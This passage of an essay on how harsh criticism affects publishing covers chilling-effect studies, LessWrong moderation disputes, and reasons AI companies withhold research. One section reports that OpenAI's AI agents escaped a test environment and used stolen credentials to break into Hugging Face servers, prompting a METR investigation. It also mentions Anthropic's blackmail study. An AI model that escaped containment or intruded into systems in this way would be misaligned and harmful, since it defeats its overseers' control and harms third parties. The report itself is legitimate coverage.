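In this model, when critics are mild, a researcher publishes whatever a check of her paper would show, so she has no reason to check. When they are extremely harsh, she publishes nothing, and again has no reason to check. In between, fear of criticism makes her more careful, much as Yarkoni said it did for him. This depends on critics being able to tell sound papers from unsound ones. If they attack 60 percent of all papers regardless of soundness, she has no reason to check however harsh the critics are, because a sound paper is as likely to be attacked as an unsound one.

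The model leaves out a lot. An author who finds an error can often correct it and publish, which makes checking more attractive. An attack may hurt less if the author later turns out to be right, and some authors welcome the attention. But the model is still useful for deciding what to look for in the evidence: whether the attacks were related to the quality of the work, how much the authors had to lose, and whether they responded by improving their work or by hiding it.

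### Researchers whom politicians attacked

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican in the US House of Representatives, proposed canceling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research. Four of the grants paid for studies of sexual behavior. The House rejected the proposal by two votes. That October, members of Congress asked the NIH's director to justify ten grants, but a committee employee then mistakenly sent him a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers instead. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed the grants, concluded that all the studies were scientifically sound, and canceled none.

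In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) asked the researchers what they had done since. She interviewed 30 of them and then surveyed everyone involved, and 82 replied, about half.

Fifty-one percent said they had removed words that might attract attention, such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange", from the titles and abstracts of later grant applications. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk,'" one said. Another 7 percent had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people from sexual minorities. Seventeen percent, or about 14 people, had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. Four had changed careers or moved because of the controversy, including one who left academic research.

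Some people reacted with defiance. Ten percent felt pride when they learned they were on the list, and another 37 percent felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Several called being listed a badge of honor and said it made them more determined to finish their work. Even researchers in this group censored themselves in some way.

This was close to the case in the model where critics cannot tell good work from bad. Most of the researchers assumed that the coalition had made its list by searching a public database for keywords, and the NIH found nothing wrong with the science. The researchers who dropped studies therefore probably dropped some good ones.

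Kempner's results don't apply easily to a dispute on LessWrong. The critics in her study were members of Congress who threatened research funding, whereas a hostile commenter can't cancel a grant. The researchers were also recalling decisions from two or three years before, and their careers had since changed for other reasons. Kempner states that her study cannot show that the controversy caused the self-censorship. It is also unclear which way the sample is biased, since three people refused to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, while eight were eager to tell their stories.

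All but eight of the 82 researchers had already applied to the NIH again. The most common reaction, and the mildest, was to reword applications, and most of those who did so considered the change cosmetic. Others thought it did harm, because colleagues could no longer find innovative projects in the database. Kempner also could not check whether funding for research on sexuality had fallen, because a keyword search would miss the reworded grants. A chilling effect can therefore make research harder to find without reducing the amount of it.

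### Expected and actual damage to reputation

Most public criticism is a greater threat to an author's reputation than to their grants. Authors may hold back work because they overestimate the damage to their reputation. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, tested for this overestimate in 281 published scientists, most of them probably psychologists.

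Each scientist imagined that another laboratory had twice failed to replicate a finding, published the failure and blogged about it. Half imagined this happening to a finding of their own that they were proud of, and the rest to a prominent finding by someone else. All of them then answered 15 questions about the original researcher's reputation, such as whether people would suspect questionable methods or avoid working with that person. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores meant more damage, those who imagined their own finding averaged 2.87, and those who imagined someone else's averaged 2.24. The difference is about as large as the typical spread of answers within each group.

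Fetterman and Sassenberg concluded that scientists overestimate the harm a failed replication would do them. But scientists who imagined their own finding had to predict what "other scientists would" think, while the others reported what "I would" think. The two groups' answers may differ because people wrongly believe they are more forgiving than their colleagues. If so, the prediction of 2.87 might be about right.

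In half of the experiment's scenarios, the original researcher then posted online that "it looks like I was wrong", and in the other half the researcher insisted that the effect was real. Scientists judging someone else were kinder to the researcher who admitted the mistake (an average score of 2.09) than to the one who refused (2.38). Scientists imagining themselves in that position expected almost no difference between admitting it (2.85) and refusing to (2.90). An author who doesn't realize that an admission helps has one more reason to fear publishing something that may be wrong.

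The study used a convenience sample, much of it recruited through Twitter, where scientists may be unusually sympathetic to replication. The scenario was hypothetical, and Fetterman and Sassenberg suspect that real targets would have shown larger effects. They did not compare harsh and mild criticism. They measured expectations about reputation but did not ask whether anyone would have withheld a paper.

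Later experiments suggest that the fear has some basis. In *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*, Ashburn-Nardo, Moss-Racusin and colleagues (2022) had two groups, working adults and students, read an invented news article about an attempt to replicate a psychologist's research. Readers thought much worse of the psychologist's competence, integrity and likability when the attempt failed than when it succeeded. The researchers had predicted that a failed replication would harm women more than men, partly because of anecdotes about attacks on female scholars, but found no sign of this in either group.

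They took the size of the effect as a sign of the "tremendous negative impact" that replication can have on psychologists' careers. The experiments don't support a conclusion that strong. The readers weren't on hiring committees, and each had only one article to go on. The failed replication was also compared with a successful one, which may itself improve a scientist's reputation, so part of the gap could come from that improvement rather than from harm caused by the failure.

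Data on actual careers are more reassuring. Chen and colleagues found no sign that critical letters made lead authors publish less. But these scientists had papers in leading journals, and their critics wrote short letters that an editor had approved. The result may not hold for a graduate student facing several hundred hostile replies on X.

### Controversial subjects and public hostility

Surveys suggest that many academics censor themselves at least sometimes. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) cites a national survey of faculty at four-year US colleges, in which 34 percent said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research. A quarter said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. Ninety-one percent were at least somewhat likely to do so in at least one of several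 settings, including meetings and social media, but that figure includes people who would censor themselves only outside their published work.

These answers concern controversial conclusions more than harsh criticism of methods. Clark and colleagues describe another survey, which asked 468 American psychology professors about conclusions that they thought nobody could mention without punishment. Many of these conclusions were about historically disadvantaged groups. Professors who believed such a conclusion were more likely to keep quiet about it than those who didn't. If this is typical, published discussion on these subjects makes the field look more united than it is. This bias would exist whether the conclusions were right or wrong, because the professors feared a reaction to their beliefs rather than to the quality of their evidence.

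Clark and colleagues define censorship as an attempt to keep an idea from an audience for reasons other than poor quality, and they acknowledge that it is hard to identify. A reviewer who dislikes a paper's conclusion can reject the paper for its small sample and sincerely believe that the sample is the reason. An author can also mistake a deserved rejection for censorship. Clark and colleagues recommend looking for double standards across many decisions, such as a flaw that reviewers overlook in papers whose conclusions they like. It is also hard to tell why an author gave up on a paper, because she may tell herself that she fears the critics when she actually doubts the result, or the reverse.

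Hostility from the general public may have different effects from criticism by colleagues. For *Public backlash against science communicators*, Mede and Volk (2026) interviewed 15 people in nine countries, nearly all of whom handled communication for universities or research institutes. All 15 either knew of scientists who had censored themselves after a backlash or assumed that this happened. Some described scientists abandoning a contested research topic. Milder reactions included turning down particular interviews or leaving a social media site. An Australian communicator knew a researcher who would no longer attend community events.

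The withdrawal was rarely total or permanent. A Swedish communicator recalled a scientist who announced that he would stop researching COVID-19 but kept writing opinion articles and speaking to general audiences. The communicator thought he had stayed away for perhaps a couple of weeks. Others pointed out that the scientists who remain most visible are those willing to put up with sustained hostility, so they are a poor guide to how other scientists feel.

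Most of the communicators interviewed were more likely to consider criticism illegitimate when it made a fair point rudely than when it made a bad point politely. If scientists react the same way, a critic who makes a correct objection rudely risks both silencing the author and having the objection dismissed. But communications staff manage relations with the public and may care more about politeness than most scientists do.

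Mede and Volk's interviews with 15 communicators cannot show how common self-censorship is among scientists, because the communicators knew of it only secondhand and the study left out volunteers with no experience of backlash. The communicators called harassment rare, and one in Austria estimated that it took up 0.1 to 0.4 percent of the work. A scientist who stops giving media interviews may also still publish as many papers as before.

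### Forum authors who stopped posting

Most of the testimony from AI safety comes from people who write on forums. Many of them are unpaid, so the model predicts that harsh comments will deter them sooner than they would deter academics. Sabien's *Killing Socrates* quotes Vaniver, a longtime LessWrong user who had tried to find out why the site was attracting little new material. Some commenters had proposed being even harsher so that authors would write better posts. But when Vaniver asked authors what would get them to write more, they said that harsh comments were "a huge drawback" and that they didn't post because of them. The commenter whom former authors complained about most often had never written a post.

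Duncan Sabien argues more generally that a critic can ask an author to define a word in seconds, while answering may take the author an hour. An author who doesn't answer looks evasive, as Alfour also complained. Sabien compares such critics to Socrates, who questioned others without defending a position of his own. He thinks a community needs one or two such critics, but that a large number will drive away the people who produce something.

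He also describes how some authors leaving could cause others to leave. Suppose critics on a forum write 200 harsh comments a week and 100 authors receive two each. If the 20 most sensitive authors leave, the remaining 80 receive two and a half each, which may be too many for the next most sensitive group. This assumes that the critics keep writing as much as before. They might instead lose interest as the number of posts falls, and the departures would then stop on their own.

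An anonymous user reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum with Sabien's permission. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI safety. The user had been on the forum for over seven years and had more or less stopped posting on both sites for the reasons Sabien gave. One reader replied that posting caused them anxiety. Another had heard from several prominent members of the movement that they hated posting and were scared of the comments.

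One commenter explained how correct criticism could keep research from being published. A writer begins with a rough premise, such as "adults are smarter than kids", and someone interrupts to point out that some children are smarter than some adults. This is true but irrelevant to the larger argument, which it derails. After enough such interruptions, the writer expects another while typing the premise and abandons the draft. Even polite interruptions can have this effect if there are enough of them.

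It is hard to tell how common any of this is. The anonymous user guessed that for every well-known person who leaves, between tens and more than a hundred others leave without saying anything. No count supports this guess, and the forum's visible discussion cannot show how many people leave silently. Fiske also left her witnesses in psychology anonymous, which makes it similarly hard to tell how common such cases are there.

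Vaniver approached authors who were writing little or nothing on the site, which was better than asking current users. But in the quoted passage he doesn't mention how many authors he asked or how many gave other reasons. Some may have run out of ideas or found paid work, and may have preferred to blame the comments. Readers who enjoy blunt criticism also had little reason to reply to Sabien's essay, and anyone who had left for good probably never saw it. The testimony could exaggerate the problem or understate it, but it does show that some experienced authors stopped posting and believed harsh comments were the reason.

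A more informative study would compare authors whose posts received harsh comments with authors who received equally critical but polite comments on posts of similar quality, and count how many posts each group published over the following year. Forum records would provide much of this data, but they would not include unposted drafts or people who read the comments on other people's posts and never started writing.

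Even a proven drop in posting would not show how much research had been lost. Sabien complains that commenters treat half-baked ideas as if they were poisonous. Such ideas are often wrong, so in the model, critics would be right to attack many of them. But other people can sometimes turn a wrong idea into a good one. An author may also publish elsewhere, as Hadfield-Menell did.

According to an anonymous reader of the reposted essay, some people who once admitted how scared they were to post have since joined enthusiastically in pile-ons of harsh comments.

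### Why AI companies keep research private

Public criticism is only one possible reason research goes unpublished, and at companies it is probably not the main one. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* offers some evidence that the companies and universities it covers published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023. It shows a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind, which it suggests may be due to competition and to the laboratory's new role in developing Google's Gemini models. The count covers all generative AI research, so it can't show whether safety research fell as much.

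The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI and now required researchers to convince several staff members before publishing. Former employees told the newspaper that the company had become especially reluctant to release papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look less capable or less safe than rival models such as GPT-4.

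A company that withholds a useful technique to keep it from competitors would do so regardless of how critics behaved. Withholding an unflattering safety result for fear of a bad reaction is closer to a chilling effect. Gentler criticism might help a little in that case, but not much, because customers can draw their own conclusions from an accurate result. Anthropic, at least, kept publishing unflattering results after the hostile reaction to its blackmail study.

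Former OpenAI employees give different accounts. One, a policy researcher, said that publishing was harder than it had been a few years earlier and required more approvals, and that it was much harder to publish a policy problem "without also publishing a solution". That expectation could hold back warnings that outsiders might be able to act on. The demand for a solution came from within the company, before anyone outside had seen the work. Perhaps managers expected outsiders to ask why OpenAI had not fixed the problem. Another former employee recalled that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, had mostly been free to publish, but OpenAI has since disbanded the team.

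A prominent researcher at Anthropic said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if doing so hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. In 2025 another senior researcher there said people were generally very free to publish. The main obstacle was time, because turning an internal result into a paper takes weeks that a team could spend on the next experiment, so teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. Practical constraints like this, and results too small to justify a paper, may well explain most unpublished safety research.

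Some work is also dangerous to publish. A paper that explains how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers, and a technique for supervising AI systems can make them more capable too. Researchers may have good reasons to keep such results private or share them only with other laboratories.

Employees may also face legal limits on what they can discuss, and these apply even to those who don't mind public criticism. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported in November that Google DeepMind employees in London were growing frustrated with such limits. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* identifies the restrictions as nondisclosure agreements.

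| Reason for not publishing | Example | Would gentler public criticism help? |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh or numerous comments | The forum authors whom Vaniver asked | Probably |
| Fear of bad publicity | A result that makes Gemini look less safe than a rival | A little |
| Demand for a solution | Policy problems at OpenAI | Perhaps, if managers fear being asked for one |
| Commercial secrecy | Google DeepMind's six-month delay | No |
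| Risk of misuse | A way past a model's safeguards | No |
| Cost of writing | Anthropic teams choosing between a paper and an experiment | Only if they expect to spend much time answering critics |
| Legal limits | Nondisclosure agreements | No |

Several of these reasons can apply to one paper. A manager may cite misuse when the greater worry is publicity, and the researcher may never learn which mattered more. It is therefore risky to blame critics for a company's decision not to publish, or to accept the company's own explanation.

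### Critics who fear reprisals

Researchers who publish criticism can also be afraid of the people they criticize. In late 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp released a paper arguing that the study of existential risk, including risk from AI, lacked a rigorous and safe method. Cremer called it the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written. She said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over disagreements about whether to publish it, how funders would react and whether it would upset the people it criticized.

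Cremer and Kemp wrote 28 versions of their paper and had more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they had sought out as likely skeptics. Many reviewers disagreed respectfully and improved the arguments. Others accused the pair of bad intentions, and some tried to stop publication. Cremer wrote that these were often senior scholars who worried that criticizing central figures in effective altruism would make it impossible to get money from its funders, such as Open Philanthropy, then a major supporter of AI safety research. Several people privately thanked Cremer and Kemp for saying what they would not dare to say, and some of them asked not to be named in connection with the arguments.

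Cremer conceded that she didn't know whether the fear of funders was justified. William MacAskill, a leading figure in effective altruism whose ideas the paper challenged, replied publicly that he was sorry about the pressure and would be excited to fund serious criticism of the movement's ideas. His offer may have reassured some people, but it couldn't prove that every funder felt the same way, and a researcher who depends on one or two funders may not want to risk losing their support.

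Cremer and Kemp did publish their paper, so their case is better evidence of delay and extra work for dissenters than of lost research. Cremer also complained that reviewers held the paper to a much stricter standard than work closer to the field's usual views. Some of the extra scrutiny probably improved the paper. But if only critics have to write 28 drafts, the arguments they oppose will be published with less checking than their own.

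In the model, authors publish more unsound work when critics are afraid to speak. If fear reduces the share of unsound papers that draw criticism from 60 to 20 percent, authors who know their work is unsound will publish it until c reaches 50, instead of stopping at 16.7. There would be more papers and less criticism, which people in the field could easily mistake for a healthier atmosphere.

Most of the pressure on Cremer and Kemp came privately from people who knew them and might influence their careers. An insult from a stranger on X would be less of a threat. The researchers Kempner surveyed also worried about money, although only about a third agreed they were less likely to get NIH funding because of the controversy.

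### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A recent dispute at OpenAI concerns people who examined the company's conduct from inside. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked the evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

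About a month later OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

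Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They said they had followed the company's rules and working norms at the time. They denied being the source of a leak to *The Information*, a technology news site, about models whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

| Researcher | The researcher's account |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job. |
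| Wang | OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had permission to use the account for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. |
| Balesni | He was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. He says his managers knew and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. |

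Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. The company may have evidence it can't release without exposing private or confidential information. The researchers may have been following practices OpenAI had previously tolerated. The investigation was unprecedented, and by their account the company was still writing its rules while they worked. Korbak's account and the company's could both be partly true, if he shared something with METR that OpenAI considered outside his authority.

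None of the three lost a job for publishing an objection to specific research, so this is not a clear case of reprisal for public criticism. The dismissals are relevant because METR's scrutiny depends on employees who are willing to talk to it. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals, and what OpenAI had said about them, had made former coworkers afraid to speak. They also feared that the company would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

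That testimony is secondhand and comes from people with a strong interest in the dispute, but the mechanism is plausible even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees who know only that a colleague committed a "breach of trust", and not which rule the colleague broke, may avoid a wide range of conversations, including ones the company would have approved.

Employees had been less cautious before. The letter mentions a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which 394 OpenAI employees had signed. But signing with hundreds of colleagues is safer than answering an auditor's questions alone, so the petition is weak evidence of how freely anyone would talk to METR after the dismissals. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident was already public by then, so any chilling effect from the dismissals will be on what employees tell the next investigator.

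## Rules and institutions for public criticism

Some proposals for improving public criticism set rules for individual critics, while others give powers to forum moderators or create formal places to publish objections. The evidence for these proposals comes mostly from single cases and from reasoning about incentives. The rules for critics go further than the general calls for civility in psychologists' codes of conduct by telling critics what to do before posting.

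### Restating the author's view

Under one rule, critics state the author's position in terms the author would accept before objecting to it. A demanding version is the Ideological Turing Test, which a critic passes if people who hold a view can't tell the critic's account of it from one of their own. The rule is meant to prevent misreading. A critic who had first written that the CIRL paper defines a class of problems and doesn't claim to solve them would have found it awkward to then complain that CIRL was not a solution.

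Restating an argument takes time, and strictly requiring critics to do it would exclude some useful criticism. Davis (2026), in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, recalls that readers misunderstood the conclusion of a LessWrong post he had worked on for months. He emailed his friend Said Achmiz, a commenter known for persistent questions, to explain what he had meant. Achmiz found both the explanation and a rewrite confusing, and pointed out flaws in an analogy that Davis was fond of. Davis cut the analogy, and he thinks the revised passage is less engaging but clear. Achmiz could not have restated the argument, and Davis needed to know that in order to make the passage clear.

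Passing the test also shows only that the critic has understood the view, and the objection still needs an argument. Vaniver, who sits on the board of the organization that runs LessWrong, defended the site's newer norms partly by saying that he could usually see his opponents' point while they rarely saw his. Davis replied that a professor of comparative religion could probably describe Islam better than most atheists, but that this doesn't make atheism false. A sensible version of the rule would also accept "I can't tell whether you mean A or B" in place of a restatement.

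### Answering the content

Another rule is that critics should respond to what an author wrote, not to the author's supposed motive, as in Flowerree and Satta's default against calling people grandstanders. This protects honest authors from wrong guesses. Ngo, for example, had to withdraw his guess about Amodei's attitude to secrecy, but his argument about RLHF didn't depend on that guess.

The drawback is that some true criticisms concern how a person or company reached a conclusion. In an older LessWrong debate, one participant feared no longer being able to say that the process behind an opinion was untrustworthy, and not just that the opinion was false. Readers took such statements as attacks and kept suggesting a softer "equivalent" that left out the criticism of the process.

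A critic can often describe the process without guessing at the motive. "The company ran 40 tests and published 6" gives readers a reason to doubt the published results even if everyone involved was sincere, and someone with access to the records can check it. "The company only wants to look safe" is much harder to check and, even if true, doesn't show which result is wrong.

### Showing a draft to the people criticized

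Critics make mistakes too, and the people they criticize are often best placed to find them. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a team that announced a defense against adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool an AI system) did not work. The team later found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. Sending a draft to the defense's developers might have exposed the errors earlier, though this kind of review doesn't catch every mistake. Lifland read titotal's critique of "AI 2027" before publication, and titotal still had to withdraw the word "falsehood" afterwards.

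One argument against showing authors a draft of the criticism is that it delays publication. Suppose a flawed post gets 70 percent of its readers in its first week. A critic who waits two weeks for the author's comments will miss most of the post's readers unless they come back.

The wait also gives the target time to apply pressure. An author can ask for another week, then raise a new point about each revision, or write to the critic's supervisor. Some people who saw Cremer and Kemp's paper before publication tried to stop it. A moderator of the Effective Altruism Forum knew of several critics who were willing to revise their drafts and were drawn into long private exchanges. The moderator suspected that some critics in this position never published.

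That moderator recommended giving notice without negotiating. The critic sends the draft a week or two ahead but has no duty to change it, and may skip notice if the matter is urgent or the target is likely to retaliate. The forum would not ban anyone for skipping it. This keeps most of the benefit, since the target can still point out a plain error and prepare a reply, and a fixed publication date makes stalling pointless. The exception for retaliation is important because this approach does little for a graduate student whose target can damage her career within a week.

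### The ban of Said Achmiz

Moderators can enforce rules that critics would not choose for themselves. In 2025 LessWrong's head moderator, Habryka, banned Said Achmiz from the site for three years. He explained the ban in a post of about 9,000 words, *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, and wrote that he had spent about a hundred hours almost every year trying to get Achmiz to comment differently (Habryka, 2025).

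Achmiz often asked authors for definitions and examples and told them their answers were inadequate, but he seldom insulted anyone openly. In Habryka's account, a typical thread began with a question that made the author look negligent for not having already answered it. The author wrote a long reply, Achmiz dismissed it, and the exchange continued until the author gave up. If anyone asked what standard the author had failed to meet, Achmiz denied that he was passing judgment.

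Like Sabien, Habryka thought that answering a critical comment takes much longer than writing one, and guessed about five times as long. He argued that authors could not realistically ignore such comments, because Achmiz made ignoring them look like an admission of ignorance. Achmiz had written in 2020 that authors who ignore simple requests for clarification should be assumed to be ignorant. Davis points out that Achmiz explained the same day that someone else could answer, or the author could answer in later work. In 2023, Achmiz also told people to ignore and downvote any comment they thought useless.

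Habryka feared that LessWrong's members might protect one another's reputations with empty praise, as people do on LinkedIn, or sneer at everything without saying exactly what was wrong. He credited Achmiz with protecting the site from empty praise but thought Achmiz was pushing it toward sneering.

The length of the ban reflected an argument from the economics of crime. If an offense brings a gain g and the offender is caught with probability p, a punishment S deters it only if

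S > g ÷ p.

If breaking a rule brings a gain of 10 and a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the punishment has to exceed 50 to deter it. Habryka applied this reasoning to hostility disguised as a question. Such hostility is hard to prove because it looks so much like an honest question, so moderators who punish it severely will also punish some honest questioners severely, a harm the formula leaves out.

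The moderators had tried milder measures first.

| Year | Measure | What followed, by the moderators' account |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | An official warning, with a one-month suspension for the next one | One moderator vaguely recalled that Achmiz mostly avoided the behavior for a couple of years |
| From 2018 | A tool that let authors ban commenters from their own posts | Achmiz said that authors who used it were acting in bad faith and deserved censure |
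| 2023 | A limit of three comments per post per week, for three months | He improved for a few months and then went back to criticizing authors who used the tool |

Habryka had also suggested paying Achmiz between $10,000 and $100,000 to comment less or differently. He valued Achmiz's other work, which included building GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, and said this had made the moderators much slower to ban him.

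Habryka considered appointing independent judges but decided against it. He thought that judges would have to be paid to do such hard work well, that panel members rarely care enough about the outcome, and that organizations often use committees to make decisions harder to attack. He preferred to have one person whom users could argue with and blame. The drawback is that Habryka judged the case himself after arguing with Achmiz for years. He partly made up for this by letting Achmiz answer questions under the announcement for two weeks and offering to add a statement from Achmiz to the post.

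### The evidence about discouraged authors

In June 2025, Habryka claimed that Achmiz in particular had discouraged several authors, whom he named, and "dozens of others" from using the site. Davis checked this claim. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of those named, told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember dealing with him. Habryka answered that the name had come up in a conversation around 2019, and Alexander later said that he basically trusted Habryka's memory. Jacob Falkovich, also named, had written in 2018 that his impression of Achmiz turned from negative to positive once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose.

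Davis found five authors who had complained about Achmiz in their own words. Sabien had kept a post off LessWrong because of him. But two of the five had also said that they didn't want a sitewide ban or that the tool letting authors ban users from their own posts seemed a good solution. Davis thinks that tool was enough, since eight users had banned Achmiz with it. Habryka thought it had failed because Achmiz went on criticizing authors who used it. By Davis's account, Achmiz was mostly defending himself or finishing discussions that a ban had cut short.

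Davis is not a neutral judge, since he is a friend of Achmiz and writes that he holds the moderators in "extreme disdain". But anyone can read Falkovich's comment or ask Alexander. Davis's check is a reason to be careful with other secondhand reports that critics drove authors away, including Vaniver's.

Habryka said he would have banned Achmiz for his comments even if no authors had complained. Davis replied that if Achmiz did so much damage, prominent authors should be complaining, so a shortage of reliable complaints is evidence against that claim. That seems right, though people who quietly stop posting don't always complain.

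### Less criticism or better criticism

One commenter on the announcement predicted that discouraging low-effort criticism would produce "less criticism not better criticism". The commenter argued that critics gain little from writing a careful rebuttal, even when they think they have found a fatal flaw in an average post. Everyone soon forgets a correct rebuttal along with the post, but a mistaken one stays up and embarrasses its writer. A quick question takes less effort and carries less risk, so for many posts, people who are discouraged from asking one will say nothing.

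The same commenter valued even unproductive questions because they give readers information that a post with no comments doesn't. Such a question shows that at least one person read the post and found no worse problem, and the reply shows how the author handles possible mistakes.

A moderator disagreed, saying that unpleasant threads also put off people who write good criticism, including him. Another user said the ban would not change his behavior and listed careful critical comments that had earned him respect, including one that brought an offer of about $700. A third user found Achmiz annoying but thought the site already had too few people willing to ask, "This seems questionable, why do you believe it?"

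Both effects are plausible, and which is larger may depend on the post. A well-known author's post will attract careful critics anyway, because finding a flaw in it brings recognition, but a post by an unknown author might get only a quick question or nothing. Nobody in this exchange counted critical comments before and after the ban. A useful count would also include how often a comment led an author to change something, because a fall in questions that changed nothing would matter little.

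### Alfour, Habryka and the tobacco comparison

The dialogue between Habryka and Alfour concerned openly aggressive comments. Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, had posted a list of common impressions of the company and explained which were accurate. A commenter replied with a parody about the cigarette maker Philip Morris International. It included, for example, the concession that most Philip Morris employees had not joined mainly to reduce the harm from smoking. Alfour asked Habryka to delete a few comments under Hilton's post.

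Alfour thought the parody amounted to "OpenAI bad" and contained no argument about the post. Habryka thought it made a serious point, that companies often correct weak versions of a criticism to seem reasonable, and he was confident that over 90 percent of readers would understand it. He also said that Hilton had not wanted the comments removed. A rule against insults would have protected Hilton, who by this account preferred a public discussion.

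Habryka argued that people need "epistemic range of motion", because a group that makes some thoughts impossible to express will also think worse about related subjects. He would therefore tolerate an aggressive comment if nobody was likely to make the point otherwise, but not if people could easily discuss the subject calmly. Alfour found this test arbitrary, because a dissenter often looks like one aggressive person among many calm ones.

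Alfour had assumed that the moderators allowed the comments because the target was OpenAI. Davis suspected something similar about the ban. He had called authors' complaints "pathetic cry-bullying", and Habryka warned him that strawmanning authors in this way could get him banned in other threads. Since Habryka had also objected to Achmiz's disguised hostility, Davis concluded that the target of the aggression mattered, not its form. Habryka had in fact written that one of a moderator's jobs is to steer what people are rude about.

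A moderator who judges each case by its value will seem biased to anyone who can't see the reasoning. Alfour suggested a single page explaining the site's approach to moderation, and Habryka admitted that there wasn't one. While writing the ban announcement, Habryka started redesigning a page that lists past moderation decisions. Users could at least use such a list to check whether critics of OpenAI get more freedom than critics of popular LessWrong authors.

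### A refutations track at conferences

Journals tightly restrict critiques of their papers, and the large machine learning conferences give critics even fewer options. Schaeffer and colleagues note that these conferences have no editorial board to remove a flawed paper after acceptance and no way to attach a correction to it. ICLR lets the public comment on submissions, but few people see the comments.

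One of their examples comes from OpenAI's research on RLHF. The researchers used best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a scoring program picks the best. They gave a formula for how far this shifts the model's output from its usual behavior, measured by a quantity called the KL divergence:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Later researchers showed that the formula gives only an upper limit. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, choosing the best of four answers changes nothing, so the true value is 0, but the formula gives 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64. Other studies had relied on the formula, and as far as Schaeffer and colleagues knew, nobody had checked whether those studies' results would change.

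Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences such as NeurIPS create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Reviewers would ask whether a submission was correct, addressed a central claim, tried to improve the scientific record, and concerned influential work. Submissions would have to keep a professional tone and discuss the research rather than the researchers. The criticized authors could respond, and the conference would link each accepted critique to the original paper.

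The link may be the most valuable part, because citation studies suggest that most readers of a disputed paper never see the criticism. The track would also give critics a reason to publish their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new training method had looked good only because its authors had set up the rival method badly. He explained this on Twitter but never published a paper on it because he thought the field would not value one.

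Important refutations already appear in the main conference program, and some have won awards. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that refutations are harder to get accepted, since some reviewers don't care about the original paper and others have ties to its authors. They also say the track could attract petty or hostile submissions, which they hope the review criteria and the criticized authors' right of reply would limit.

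Schaeffer and colleagues are less convincing about labor. They argue against reforming peer review because conferences lack qualified reviewers, with more than 27,000 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025. Refutations are especially slow to check, and the new track would need reviewers from the same overworked group. Favoring critiques of influential papers would save some effort but leave less popular papers unexamined, as also happens on forums. They expect a conference to start with a pilot, which could measure whether readers of the original papers followed the links.

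### Collaboration between opponents

Opponents can also work together in an adversarial collaboration, where both sides agree in advance on a test, run it and publish the result jointly. Each side can correct the other's misreadings before publication. The collaboration can also produce new research, such as Worm and Hilborn's joint paper on fisheries.

A version that takes less work is a joint account of a disagreement. In the debate about untrustworthy opinions, one participant proposed that disputes start in private, on the understanding that they will usually become public later. The two sides would then publish a summary they both endorsed. Either could veto publication, but someone who thought the other was using the veto to hide wrongdoing could ignore it. This would let people think aloud without an audience, but the veto would protect them only as long as the other side considered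 its use fair.

LessWrong built a dialogue format for exchanges between authors and critics, partly to give both equal prominence. Habryka and Alfour used it more than a year after the comments that had confused Alfour, and by the end he said his confusion was mostly resolved. A moderator later wrote that the format had not succeeded very well, mainly because dialogues were hard to read and difficult for two authors to coordinate. Collaboration also requires two willing people with time to spare. Hadfield-Menell would not read even a conciliatory summary from Habryka, so a joint paper was unlikely.

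### Invited outside review

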